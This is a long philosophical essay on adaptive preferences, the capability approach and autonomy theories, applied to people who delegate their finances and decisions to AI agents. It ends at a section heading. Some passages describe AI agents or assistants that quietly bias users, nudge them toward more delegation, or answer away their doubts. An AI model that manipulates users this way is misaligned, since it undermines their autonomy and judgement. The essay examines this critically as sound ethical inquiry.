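Cholbi holds that a preference is adaptive only if it arises under unjust conditions, and he thinks present working conditions qualify. Nearly everyone has to work to live decently. In Britain, three-fifths of people in poverty live in a household where somebody has a job. Employers test staff for drugs, monitor their screens and restrict what they can say, and Cholbi doubts that people would accept such treatment elsewhere in life. He acknowledges that many workers, especially skilled and well-paid ones, have fairer conditions.

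But people can form a desire under unjust conditions without forming it because of them, as the kidnapped pianist did. Cholbi proposes two marks that distinguish desires shaped by injustice.

He calls one of them unthinkability. A person knows that other people choose differently but regards the alternative as not for them. In a society that bars women from universities, many women may not want to attend one, and may never have considered it something they could want. Cholbi believes most people now regard a life without work in much the same way. They can imagine it, but they can't take it seriously as a life they might lead.

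The other mark, underdetermination, is a mismatch between someone's overall judgement of a thing and their judgements of its parts. Cholbi cites a 2008 survey in which 51% of American workers were satisfied with their jobs overall, but fewer than half were "very satisfied" with any of six aspects of them. In a later survey, about two-thirds of workers said they often worked at high speed or to tight deadlines, and at least two-thirds said their working conditions weren't the ones they wanted. Yet four in five found their work meaningful in some way. Cholbi thinks only powerful social conditioning could make people want something so much while disliking so many of its parts.

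The surveys don't support this conclusion very well. People can be satisfied without being very satisfied, so the 2008 figures needn't conflict. The six aspects were hours, training, health benefits, pensions, retirement age and income, which leaves out the work itself and one's colleagues. People can also complain about their present job and still want a job, just as people who hate their flat still want somewhere to live. Cholbi himself notes that many of the complaints concern things that employers or governments could change.

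### Is the wish to decide adaptive too?

Ben could make a similar argument about the wish to run one's own life. Until recently, hardly anyone could hire a competent helper to run their affairs. People had to make their own decisions, so believing that this was admirable would have been comforting. Ben might compare them to a fox who had only lemons to eat and decided that lemons were sweet. Many people can't take seriously a life in which something else picks their job or plans their week, though they know that some people have always lived under the direction of an abbot or a parent. They also complain about comparing insurance, doing their taxes and deciding what to have for dinner, but still insist on being in charge.

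Injustice doesn't help much in telling the two attitudes apart. Most people's lack of a full-time assistant was never unjust, so Cholbi's condition doesn't count against the ordinary wish to decide. It doesn't count against Ben's attitude either, if nobody has wronged him. In some cases, injustice even creates a difficulty for those who value deciding. A woman whose husband controlled all her money may have come to love managing it because of how he treated her. His injustice shaped her preference, and not in the accidental way that the kidnapper shaped the pianist's. Enoch's account therefore seems to imply that her love of independence is less autonomous, which is hard to believe. Enoch could reply that she has since made the preference her own. Cholbi says that a related preference, the desire to overturn the unjust conditions themselves, is probably not adaptive.

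Asking who profits doesn't help either, because businesses can profit whether people prefer to delegate or to decide for themselves. An AI company gains when people like delegating, but a stockbroker who charges for each trade gains when people like picking their own shares.

The rich have long been able to leave decisions to stewards, secretaries and financial advisers, yet many have still made a good many themselves. If people valued making their own decisions only because they had to make them, the rich should have stopped valuing it. Cholbi similarly reports that lottery winners and retirees often keep working when they hardly need the money. He cites this as a sign of how entrenched the desire to work is, but it could equally be a sign that work is worth having. The same problem arises with the participants in the quiz experiment who gave up part of their expected winnings to bet on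 themselves. They had an alternative, but they had grown up in a world that mostly offered none.

Underdetermination is more useful because it affects some decisions more than others. A person who dislikes every form they fill out and still insists on doing all their own paperwork resembles Cholbi's worker. But people who want to choose their own friends, work or religion can often explain what they value about each of those choices, so their overall attitude doesn't go beyond their particular judgements. Cholbi also thinks we have stronger reason to object to interference with people's capacity to set their ends than with their capacity to find the means. Some of people's present attachment to handling the means themselves may well be left over from a time when they had little help. The wish to choose one's ends has better support, though a sceptic could say that people learned their reasons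 for it along with the wish.

People also differ in how easily they can discover that they were wrong. Someone who values deciding too highly can pay for an agent for a month and then cancel, although that month may itself begin to change what they want. Ana can test her preference just as easily in the other direction. Ben would have to relearn several skills before he could make a fair comparison, and Dev can't make one at all while the banks refuse to deal with him. None of this shows that deciding is worth more than Ben thinks. But people who aren't sure have a reason to want the old way kept open while they find out, and in the job market that would require employers to keep reading letters that applicants wrote themselves.

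## Is a capability lost if nobody wants to use it?

Keeping the old way of doing things available costs money, and people who never intend to go back to it may wonder what they would get in return. Suppose every job applicant comes to prefer using an AI agent, and employers then stop reading application letters. If only satisfaction matters, nobody has lost anything. The capability approach, pioneered by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and developed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, judges people's lives partly by what they could do if they chose, so it can treat the end of that option as a loss even if nobody wants to use it.

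### Small mercies

Sen thought neither resources nor satisfaction was a good measure of how well people live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes an example from his 1979 lecture, in which two people have the same resources but one is disabled. She has to spend a good part of hers on a wheelchair and still can't get into buildings that have no ramp, so she can do much less than the other person. But if she is cheerful and the other person is hard to please, a government that tried to make them equally satisfied would give more to the person who needed it less.

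People who have been deprived for a long time may also learn to expect little. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes Sen's remark that someone who is underfed, homeless and ill can still be very happy after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes a similar case, Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no prospect of promotion. She didn't protest, because she took it for granted that things would stay that way, so anyone who judged the kiln by her complaints would have thought it was fair.

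These cases are persuasive partly because hunger and unfair pay are plainly bad. Ben is well fed, and his agent probably gets him better prices than he ever got himself. If he has lost something according to the capability approach, it must be a different kind of loss.

### What a person could do

In the capability approach, a functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as voting or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, which requires more than a legal right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a citizen who may legally vote but has no transport and lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station. She lacks the capability to vote, whereas someone who lives next door to the polling station and stays at home on election day has the capability but doesn't use it.

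Sen makes the same contrast with food. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one fasting could choose to eat. Ana is like the person who fasts, because she doesn't do her own accounts but could start next week.

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, separates what is inside the person from what is outside. Internal capabilities are abilities and traits that a person has developed, such as political skill or self-confidence. Combined capabilities are those abilities together with social, political and economic conditions that let the person use them. People who can argue well about politics but live under censorship have the internal capability for political speech without the combined one. The four delegators differ in a similar way:

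| | Has the skills to run their own affairs? | Would banks and employers deal with them directly? | Combined capability to manage without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Not any more | Yes | Not until he relearns |
| Cleo | Never developed them | Possibly | No |
| Dev | Yes, for now | No | No |

Ben is in much the same position as the citizen without transport. Nobody forbids him to run his own affairs, but he would need a few weekends of study first. How serious an obstacle that is depends on how much warning he gets. He has plenty of time to prepare if he decides to leave the AI company at the end of the year, but not if the service closes overnight in the week his mortgage is up for renewal.

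The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, whose work Nussbaum takes up, use "capability security" to mean being able to count on keeping a capability. Nussbaum illustrates it with Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who had escaped an abusive husband and depended on a loan from her brothers. The loan gave her opportunities, but her brothers could have called it in or turned her out of the house. A later loan from a women's organisation was safer, because she could keep it by working regularly and making the payments. Ben's agent gives him many opportunities, but on terms closer to those of the brothers' loan. He may feel quite safe, but in Nussbaum's view feeling safe doesn't make his capabilities secure.

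It is harder to say why an opportunity that someone will never use is worth having. Economists have often valued a set of options by the value of its best option. Letting an AI choose her pension fund is worth $50 to Maya, and choosing it herself is worth $20. By this measure, having both options is worth $50, the same as having only the AI, so she would lose nothing if the pension provider stopped letting customers choose. Nussbaum rejects the measure because she thinks freedom to choose is valuable in itself. She concedes that capabilities would be pointless if people slept through their lives and never used any of them. She also thinks some opportunities are unimportant, such as a child's chance to learn to whistle "Yankee Doodle" while standing on her head, and Ben might say the same about comparing insurance policies.

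### Where agency comes in

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities to separate important opportunities from trivial ones, and argues that a just society must secure a minimum of each for every citizen. The list includes health, play and relationships with other people, but two items directly concern agency. Practical reason is the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on how to plan one's life. Control over one's environment includes taking part in political choices, owning property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

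Nussbaum gives practical reason a special role because she thinks it should run through all the other capabilities. If people are well nourished but have no power to plan their own health and diet, she writes, others are looking after them "the way we take care of infants". She is objecting to the lack of power, so her criticism doesn't apply to someone like Ana, whose agent orders the groceries but who could change the order or do the shopping herself.

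Bookkeeping isn't on the list, so Ben could have lost it and still be able to think about what he wants from life. He would fall short only if he had lost that ability too, or if it depends on some of the knowledge he has lost, as it probably does to some extent. Someone who doesn't know how much he spends can't sensibly consider working fewer hours, though he could ask the agent and then think about its answer.

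Sen leaves the list open, but he separates agency from well-being. In lectures published in 1985, he treats well-being as how well a person's own life is going, and agency as the pursuit of whatever the person values, even if it does them no good. A doctor who leaves a comfortable job to work in a war zone may have less well-being but achieve more of what she cares about. Ben may gain well-being but lose agency, sleeping better while doing less to bring about the things he values.

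Whether Ben would then have less agency depends on a distinction in Sen's *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) between the things a person values simply happening and the person playing an active part in making them happen. Ben's agent could bring about much of what he values while leaving him little to do. Sen also argues that people can keep their effective freedom when somebody else is in control, as long as that person does what they would choose, and does it because they would choose it. If Ben decided to give a tenth of his income to charity, and his agent then arranged it, he would be free in this sense. But this requires that there be something Ben would choose. If he goes for years without considering what his savings are for, the agent will have fewer of his wishes to follow, and the company's default settings will increasingly determine what happens to his money.

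### Mill on using one's faculties

Over a long enough period, a capability becomes difficult to separate from its use. A person who has fasted for a day can eat whenever they like, but after weeks without food an ordinary meal can be dangerous. Nussbaum accepts that the line between internal and combined capabilities isn't sharp, because people usually develop an ability by using it and may lose it if they have no chance to use it.

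John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He claims that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that someone who does a thing because it is the custom makes no choice. In his view, these powers are like muscles and improve only with use. A person who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, whereas choosing his own requires him to observe, predict what will follow, gather what he needs to decide, and have the self-control to stick to his decision.

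Mill was worried about custom and public opinion, but an agent that settles everything by default gives its user just as little practice. Mill also imagines machines in human form that could build houses, try court cases and say prayers. He thinks exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss, because it matters what sort of people do these things, as well as that somebody does them. Ben can reject that value judgement. He will find it harder to dismiss the claim that judgement, like muscle, needs exercise, because he may one day need good judgement for something he does care about.

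The comparison with muscles is only partly convincing, however. Some skills do fade, although the colonoscopy studies differ on how much, but practical reason is broader than any one skill. Ben still decides what to say to his friends, how to vote and when to apologise. There is little reason to think that he must also compare insurance policies to stay capable of choosing a career. Mill's warning applies better to someone who consults an agent about those other decisions too. Even then, a little practice might help a lot. If Ana does her own accounts one year in three and occasionally rethinks her larger plans without help, she may well keep both abilities.

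If Mill is even partly right, the capability approach has a problem. Nussbaum wants to secure people's opportunities and leave them free to decide whether to use them. But if practical reason lasts only while people exercise it, those who stop using it for a very long time will lose that choice. People who give up sport also lose their fitness, and hardly anybody calls that an injustice, but they can still judge whether giving it up was a mistake. People who stop planning their lives need practical reason to make the same judgement.

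### Wheelchairs and agents

A critic could object that judging the four delegators by what they could do without an agent is like judging a wheelchair user's mobility by how far she can get without the wheelchair.

Disabled people have particular reason to distrust claims that someone's contentment hides a loss, because others have often dismissed their satisfaction with their lives as mere coping. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's argument that Nussbaum's approach leads to the same mistake. If a physical disability means lacking a central capability, then a disabled person who prefers her life as it is prefers something worse, and anyone applying the approach will disregard her preference as adaptive.

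*What are Adaptive Preferences?* agrees that such dismissals are insulting but denies that the capability approach requires them. A person can have the capability to use their senses without having all five. The paper cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, on how rich the world is to the touch and how much of this sighted people miss. When deaf people lack central capabilities such as education or meaningful work, it is usually because other people have designed schools and workplaces for those who can hear. A wheelchair can restore the capability for mobility if public buildings are accessible. The paper accepts that chronic pain and severe paralysis take away central capabilities however well society treats people, but it does not conclude that someone content with such a life is irrational.

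An agent could do for some people what a wheelchair does for others. A woman with a brain injury who has never been able to keep track of her bills might live alone for the first time because an agent pays them. She would have gained a capability, and it would be absurd to say that needing help means she can't run her own life. Nussbaum goes further and thinks people with severe cognitive disabilities can exercise some capabilities through a surrogate, who may even vote on their behalf.

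Ben can argue that he, too, runs his finances through his agent. He has a good case if he directs it. A wheelchair goes where its user directs it, but an agent may also choose the goals, and the user may not notice. Ben has a weaker case for calling the agent his surrogate, because Nussbaum allows a surrogate to supply part of the ability to choose when a person can't develop enough of it, and Ben developed that ability and then let it lapse.

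The same tool can also help one person and do nothing for another. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use the example of a bicycle, which greatly expands what people can do in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, but may be useless in a desert. They add that technology can change people's idea of what a capability is, as social media have done with personal relationships. The idea of managing one's own money could change in a similar way. If it came to mean approving whatever an agent suggests, Ben would have the capability by definition, and it would be harder to describe what he could do before.

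### Who decides what is on the list?

Ben could also ask why practical reason is on the list if he doesn't want it. In moral philosophy, perfectionism is the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Terlazzo argues in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014) that Nussbaum began as a perfectionist and later gave up that view, but that her treatment of adaptive preferences still relies on it.

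Nussbaum accepts some adaptation. She approves of the child who stops wanting to fly like a bird, since he would otherwise face a lifetime of frustration. To distinguish him from Jayamma, she needs a theory of how people have a right to live. On the broadest reading that Terlazzo considers, a preference is adaptive if it fails to recognise the value of something on the list. Robeyns's chapter on LibreTexts gives a narrower reading, in which the preference must also have been deformed by injustice, oppression, ignorance and unreflective habit, the last of which describes Ben rather well.

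Terlazzo thinks that respecting people as moral agents involves both letting them live by their own convictions and recognising that their preferences can be valuable even when they conflict with the list. Nussbaum does the first, because she would give Ben the opportunity to plan his life without forcing him to take it. But a state that adopted the list would officially regard his indifference to planning as a failure to see what matters.

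Nussbaum could reply that a person can value an opportunity without wanting to use it. A celibate monk may think that sexual satisfaction should be open to everybody and still choose to go without. Ben might likewise agree that everyone should be able to plan their own life but prefer not to plan his. This reply is weaker if Mill is right, because only people who practised planning would then keep the opportunity to do it.

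*What are Adaptive Preferences?* points out that Nussbaum's method may also be circular. She hopes people with very different outlooks will come to agree on the list, but she treats their preferences as reliable only if they already value what is on it. The paper proposes asking instead whether people have had the opportunity they reject. Ana and Ben ran their own affairs for years, so if they say doing so isn't essential to a good life, their opinion should count. Cleo's should count for less because she has never had the chance.

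Dev is a difficult case for this test. In some places in the paper, the test is whether a person has experienced an opportunity, and in others it is whether they had it when they formed their preference. Dev has plenty of experience doing his own banking, but he formed his low opinion of it after the banks had shut him out.

### Does adaptation explain anything?

Jayamma's pay would be unfair whatever she thought of it. This fits Dale Dorsey's objection in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that something other than adaptation must explain whatever is wrong with adaptive preferences. Philosophers usually give people's preferences a large role in morality, politics and judging what is good for a person, and they have often treated adaptive preferences as a reason to revise their theories. Dorsey thinks their focus on adaptation is a mistake, but he takes no position on whether the usual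 examples are troubling.

Two comparisons show how hard it is to answer him. A woman who worked beside Jayamma for the same wages and had never cared about money or promotion wouldn't have adapted to anything, but if the kiln treats Jayamma unfairly, it would treat her unfairly too. The wrong therefore doesn't require adaptation, and the child who gives up on flying shows that people can also adapt without being wronged. In both comparisons, the wrong depends on whether the person has lost or lacks something they should have, and how they came to accept it seems to add nothing.

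The best reply to Dorsey treats adaptation only as a reason to doubt what people report about their own lives. Sen showed how misleading such reports can be with a survey from 1944, after the Bengal famine. As *What are Adaptive Preferences?* recounts, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although the widows were more often malnourished. The widows had learned to expect little. This adaptation didn't make them ill, but a government unaware of it would have sent its doctors to the widowers.

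*What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own interests from those that are a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A widow may want her children to eat first because she cares about them more than about herself, or because she expects them to look after her later. Her preference may reflect her interests quite accurately, given her terrible circumstances, but it gives nobody a reason to think that widows are entitled to less food. A government can set it aside when deciding what it owes widows without treating them as irrational.

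Adaptation can also mislead observers who look at people's opportunities instead of their satisfaction, because they may assume that someone who doesn't use a capability has freely chosen not to. Robeyns's chapter on LibreTexts describes research by Tania Burchardt on British sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education. Past deprivation strongly influenced whether they stayed, which suggests that some of those who left had learned not to expect much from school. Robeyns also quotes development researcher David Clark, who says the general evidence for adaptation is limited and hard to interpret, so observers can also be wrong to assume it everywhere.

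If this reply is right, discovering that Ben has adapted would be a reason to check his claim that he has lost nothing, but wouldn't show that the claim is false. Someone could find out whether he would notice if the agent overpaid a bill, whether he has any idea what his savings are for, whether the agent changes course when he changes his mind, and how he would get through the first month if the service closed. His contentment is accurate if he does well on these checks, however he came to be content. Doing badly would show that he has lost something, and someone who had never cared about money would be in just as bad a position.

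## Is a wish to delegate one's own if AI use shaped it?

Checks on how Ben copes would show whether he is right to be content, but not whether his wish to delegate is his own. Suppose he does well on all of them, and so does a neighbour who wants to delegate only because a hypnotist told her to. Most people would say that the neighbour isn't running her own life. Several theories of autonomy, or self-government, offer explanations based on how a person relates to a wish or how she came to have it. These explanations don't depend on what the neighbour wants, since Ana wants the same thing.

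### Wanting to want it

In the 1970s the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. Endorsing it involves a second-order desire (a desire about her desires), the kind that guides Elster's character planning. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who takes a drug while wishing that the craving didn't move him. He contrasts this addict with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

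On this hierarchical view, some delegating resembles addiction. If a woman asks an agent every evening what to cook, and each time wishes she would stop, her wish to delegate isn't fully hers. None of the four contented delegators feels this conflict. Ana chose her arrangement, Cleo approves of hers, and Dev says he is glad to be rid of the paperwork. Ben may never have had an opinion about his own liking for delegation, but if asked, he will say it suits him. As long as all four endorse delegating, this view gives no basis for distinguishing them.

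Marilyn Friedman objected that conditioning may have produced the endorsement too. On the hierarchical view, the obedient wife in Friedman's dishwashing example governs herself when her belief in obedience overrides her reluctance. But the reluctance may be more truly hers than the belief, as John Christman explains in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988). The same could happen with delegation. Suppose Ben is slightly annoyed when his agent books the summer holiday, but suppresses the annoyance because, after years of cheerful messages from the company, he believes that capable people let small things go. The hierarchical view would still count him as governing himself.

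Asking whether Ben also endorses his endorsement only raises the same question one level up, and there is no obvious place to stop. Frankfurt later replied that people can stop when they endorse a desire "decisively", believing that no further accurate inquiry would change their minds. Christman answers that a hypnotist could also plant that conviction, along with an instruction to keep it after learning about the hypnosis. Friedman suggested that no level of desire should have special authority, and that people are autonomous when all the levels fit together. Christman objects in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that thorough enough conditioning could produce a perfectly coherent person.

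Dworkin saw part of the difficulty, and his full definition also required "procedural independence", meaning that nothing had subverted the person's ability to reflect, as hypnosis or subliminal messages would. But Colburn notes that Dworkin admitted having no general account of which influences subvert reflection.

### The same values with different histories

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised cases in which two people have the same values and differ only in how they got them. De Marco and Cyr quote one pair in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was younger but had some misgivings, so he deliberately got rid of them. Today he kills a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until last night, when a team of psychologists erased her values as she slept and implanted Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to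 kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she reflects on it, finds it fits her values exactly, and kills him. Sally passes any test of endorsement that Chuck passes, yet many people would blame him and not her.

Our reaction doesn't depend on the new values being bad. In another version, the team instills Sally's old kindness in Chuck, and many people would deny him credit for the good deeds that follow.

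Mele's cases belong to a debate about moral responsibility, and some philosophers hold that Sally is responsible for the killing. John Fischer argues that when people react to manipulated characters, they are really responding to a lack of autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. If that is true of reactions to Sally, the cases are even more directly relevant to delegation.

Imagine that Ana has a double with the same skills, the same AI agent and the same considered view of what deserves her attention. Ana reached that view over several months, whereas the double's AI company implanted it in her overnight. Frankfurt would treat them as equally autonomous, because he thought the origin of people's motives doesn't affect how autonomously they choose. A reviewer of *Manipulated Agents* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that Frankfurt could say Sally, a manipulated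 person in one of the book's examples, isn't herself that day and so doesn't really identify with her desire, but this would make her history part of his theory.

### Learning where the wish came from

Christman's account of autonomy considers a person's history from the start. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he says that a person isn't autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how she acquired it would make her disown it. He imagines a devoted revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured. If that is the only reason for her devotion, and she would reject the revolutionary cause on finding out, her devotion isn't autonomous.

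He fills in the details in a 2009 definition that Quante (2012) quotes in *Autonomous by default*. It asks whether the person

- can form intentions based on the trait and act on them
- is able to reflect critically on it
- would not feel alienated from it if she reflected on it at length, under a variety of conditions and in light of its history
- would be reflecting without anything that distorts reflection.

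Alienation is stronger than regret. Christman describes it as experiencing part of oneself as an outside force and wanting to reject it and resist its effects. People can still be autonomous if they accept a trait without enthusiasm, or if they dislike how they came to have it, as when someone thinks her parents were too strict but is content with how she turned out.

Ana passes easily, because she knows the history of her wish and approves of it. She would pass even if she had asked her agent to wean her off checking her bank balance and it had done so with small nudges she never noticed. Christman points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* that for any process that seems to subvert autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants it to shape her choices. The same nudges would be far more suspect in someone who hadn't asked for them.

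Whether Dev's wish is his own depends on how he would react to seeing how it formed, and nobody has asked him. Suppose he rereads the angry letters he wrote to the banks, and then his first resigned remarks about paperwork. He might say, "They wore me down, and I hate that I now talk like this." In that case the wish isn't his own. Or he might say, "They had no right to do it, but I wouldn't go back," which would put him in the same position as the woman with the strict parents. Colburn's ban on covert influence counts against Dev's present contentment if he could hold it only in ignorance of its cause. Christman accepts it if Dev would keep it after learning the cause, whatever his reasons.

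If Dev only winced at the letters, the verdict would be less clear. Quante complains that Christman moves between ordinary alienation and a deep kind that leaves someone unable to function as a person, and says little about the large area in between. Many people who rely on an agent and feel slightly uneasy about how that happened probably fall in that area.

Ben would have to learn about a long series of small steps, most of them sensible. He might be startled by how much he has handed over and still feel no urge to take it back. If so, he passes too, provided nothing distorts his reflection.

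### Drift and design

As far as we know from the story, nobody set out to change Ben, but that doesn't show that his wish to delegate is his own. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as gentle as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight. No one manipulated Natalie, but if Sally's new values aren't her own, it is hard to see why Natalie's would be.

More importantly, the storm bypassed Natalie's judgement, giving her no chance to consider or resist the change, whereas Ben was awake throughout and had a reason for most of what he did. He has also had years to change his mind. Mele calls a value "unsheddable" over a period if the person can't get rid of it or weaken it much in that time. Sally had only a few hours before the killing to shed hers, but Ben could try managing without his agent for a few months, and his liking for it might fade.

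Slow change creates its own difficulty, however. Suppose Ben, like Maya, would once have given up $20 to choose his own pension fund, and the figure then falls by a dollar a year until it reaches $2. Each year he looks back on the latest change and finds that he has lost very little. At the start he might have been appalled by the whole fall, but by the end his standards have changed along with the wish he is judging. The same is true of anyone who gradually loses interest in the music they loved at fifteen, so slow change alone can't make a wish alien.

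Whether a wish to delegate is one's own might depend on commercial design. Suppose Ben's company tests a thousand versions of the message in which the agent offers to take on another task, and keeps the one that persuades the most customers. The winning version arrives late in the evening, when people are tired. Nobody at the company has to know why it works or want to change anyone's values. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) notes that some accounts of manipulation emphasise the manipulator's intentions and others emphasise carelessness.

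Christman's test doesn't require an answer, because it depends only on Ben's reaction. He might well disown the wish after learning about the late-night messages, even though learning about his own gradual habits didn't make him do so. If what matters is whether his judgement was bypassed, the messages count against the wish to the extent that they bypassed it, and even if Ben was tired when he agreed at eleven at night, he could still cancel in the morning. So design for engagement gives a reason to doubt that the wish is his own, which ordinary drift doesn't, but it doesn't settle the question.

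There is some evidence that systems can reshape users in this way. Buijsman and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), who found that recommender systems readily promote polarised political content early on because this makes users more likely to accept later recommendations. That research concerns news feeds and political opinions, and doesn't show that AI agents change how much people want to decide for themselves.

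### When the AI helps with the reflecting

Christman's test depends on critical reflection, which people can also delegate. Ben could ask his agent whether he relies on it too much. It would probably reply thoughtfully, and he might accept the reply just as he accepts its choice of insurance.

Reflection on one's motives can still count if someone had help with it. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman accepts that some people may need therapy before they can examine their motives, and concludes that therapy is then necessary for their autonomy. An AI could similarly help Ben by listing everything he has handed over and when, which he couldn't do from memory. Unaided reflection is also not very reliable. Christman reviews research showing that people credit themselves for successes, blame circumstances for failures, and often misidentify their own motives. He also discusses Thomas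 Hardy's character Jude, who reflects on his passion for his cousin Sue and decides that it is friendly concern.

The danger is that the helper may lean towards one answer without the user noticing. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant secretly biased towards one side. These participants were more likely than a control group to write posts that matched the assistant's bias, and to express the same opinion when asked afterwards. Only 10% detected the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. Vicente and Matute (2023) similarly found that people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making more mistakes than others after the AI was removed.

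Both experiments tested people soon after they had used the AI, and neither examined the wish to delegate. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that such shifts could accumulate over years of use, which is plausible but unproven. An agent biased towards its own usefulness would easily influence Ben, because he already agrees with it.

They propose that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. How much this rules out depends on what "in principle" means. If being told about the change is enough, Jakesch's participants met the condition, and so would almost anyone in almost any case. If they had to notice the change unaided, most of them didn't meet it.

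Christman excludes reflection under influences that guarantee a particular result, such as torture, certain drugs, or an education that leaves people unable to raise questions. A slightly biased AI agent doesn't guarantee any result, so this condition probably wouldn't exclude its influence. His requirement that the wish survive reflection under a variety of conditions is more useful here. Ben could think over the arrangement first with the agent's help, then with a sister who distrusts the agent, and again after two weeks without using it. If he is at ease all three times, the agent's bias probably isn't what keeps him content. If his doubts go away only when the agent joins the conversation, there is reason to suspect its help.

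Some people may have delegated so much reflection that they have no settled view to consult. Christman would then ask what they would think if they did reflect, and Quante objects that this question has no good answer. If we imagine them reflecting from their present outlook, the result inherits whatever distorted that outlook, and if we use general standards of what a sensible person would think, we no longer learn what this person thinks. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous unless a doubter can point to a specific problem. A critic of Ben's choices would have to name something like the late-night messages, and couldn't rely on a general feeling that nobody could really want to live as he does. This presumption spares Ben a good deal of condescension, but it also leaves any influence that no one has detected yet unchallenged.

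### Autonomy in one area at a time

The problem is less serious if Ben has delegated only some parts of his life. People can be autonomous in general but not in a particular matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of addicted smokers, some of whom govern most of their lives but can't control their smoking.

Buijsman and colleagues call self-government within an area of skill "domain-specific autonomy", and divide it into competence and authentic values. A doctor needs to be able to make informed judgements about patients, and her priorities in treating them need to be her own. AI can weaken either one without affecting the rest of her life. They don't think every such loss matters. If a programmer and her AI now produce better programs, it may not matter that she can no longer write code unaided. They worry more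 about people losing control over their values, because a changed value is harder to notice and repair than a lost competence, which people can sometimes recover by removing the AI.

By this account Ben has lost competence with money, and the loss may be as harmless as the programmer's. Whether his financial values are still his own is a separate question. He might once have wanted to avoid debt in almost all circumstances, and now be comfortable with borrowing because his agent always presents it as normal. He may never have compared the two attitudes, but he still has a basis for doing so. Christman says that reflection can be piecemeal, so nobody has to examine their whole self from outside. Ben has never delegated lending money to friends, so he can use the caution he shows there to examine how his agent borrows. Someone who also consults an agent about friends, work and politics has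 fewer independent judgements to use.

To encourage such examination, Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", deliberate interruptions that prompt users to think about what they are doing, though they acknowledge that the evidence for it is thin. An agent might ask Ben once a year whether he still wants it to handle his savings. That would be better than never asking, but the agent would choose the wording and timing, so someone else should probably ask now and then. Buijsman and colleagues also propose giving people separate tasks instead of having them check the AI's work. This would keep people practised at using their own judgement. In one Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI read the scans independently, and either could refer a patient for more tests.

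### Every wish has a history

Ben could object that nobody chooses where their wishes come from. Ana's confidence in planning her life also has a source she didn't choose, perhaps a mother who kept meticulous accounts. If a wish had to have a chosen source to be one's own, nobody would have wishes of their own.

Historical theorists accept the premise. Christman opens *Autonomy and Personal History* by agreeing that no one is self-made. Copp, in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, argues that a child who had absorbed no values from family and society might have none. Children don't autonomously choose their first values, but acquiring them is part of becoming capable of autonomy. This is how Ana's mother differs from the psychologists who rewrote Sally, though an upbringing can also go wrong, as Cleo's may have.

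Adults also undergo large changes that they neither planned nor foresaw. De Marco and Cyr report that some defenders of Frankfurt's position appeal to new parents and religious converts, whose values may change almost beyond recognition. We usually regard the new values as theirs, so perhaps we should say the same of Sally. But a historical theorist can point to differences. A new father can still judge his new values by his old ones, whereas Sally no longer had her old values when she examined her new desire. The father can also talk to friends who knew him before, and if he learns that hormones and lack of sleep explain part of his devotion, he will probably remain devoted.

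So a historical theorist can accept most unchosen influences and object only to those that remove or bypass a person's means of questioning them. By that standard, an agent that quietly made Ben lazy about insurance did him little harm. An agent that answered each of his doubts until he stopped having any would be much worse, even if every answer was polite and reasonable. The hardest case would be an agent that had taught him to respond to any discovery about his past by saying that all wishes come from somewhere. This is true, and he might say it for good reasons, but in his case it would have the same effect as the hypnotist's instruction to keep believing after learning about the hypnosis.

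None of these tests limits what a person may want. Someone could reflect at length, consult her friends, learn the full history of her wish, and then autonomously hand over all her decisions, including the power to take them back. Some philosophers think she would then no longer be autonomous, because she would have no power left over her own life.

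## Can people govern their lives while an AI runs their affairs?

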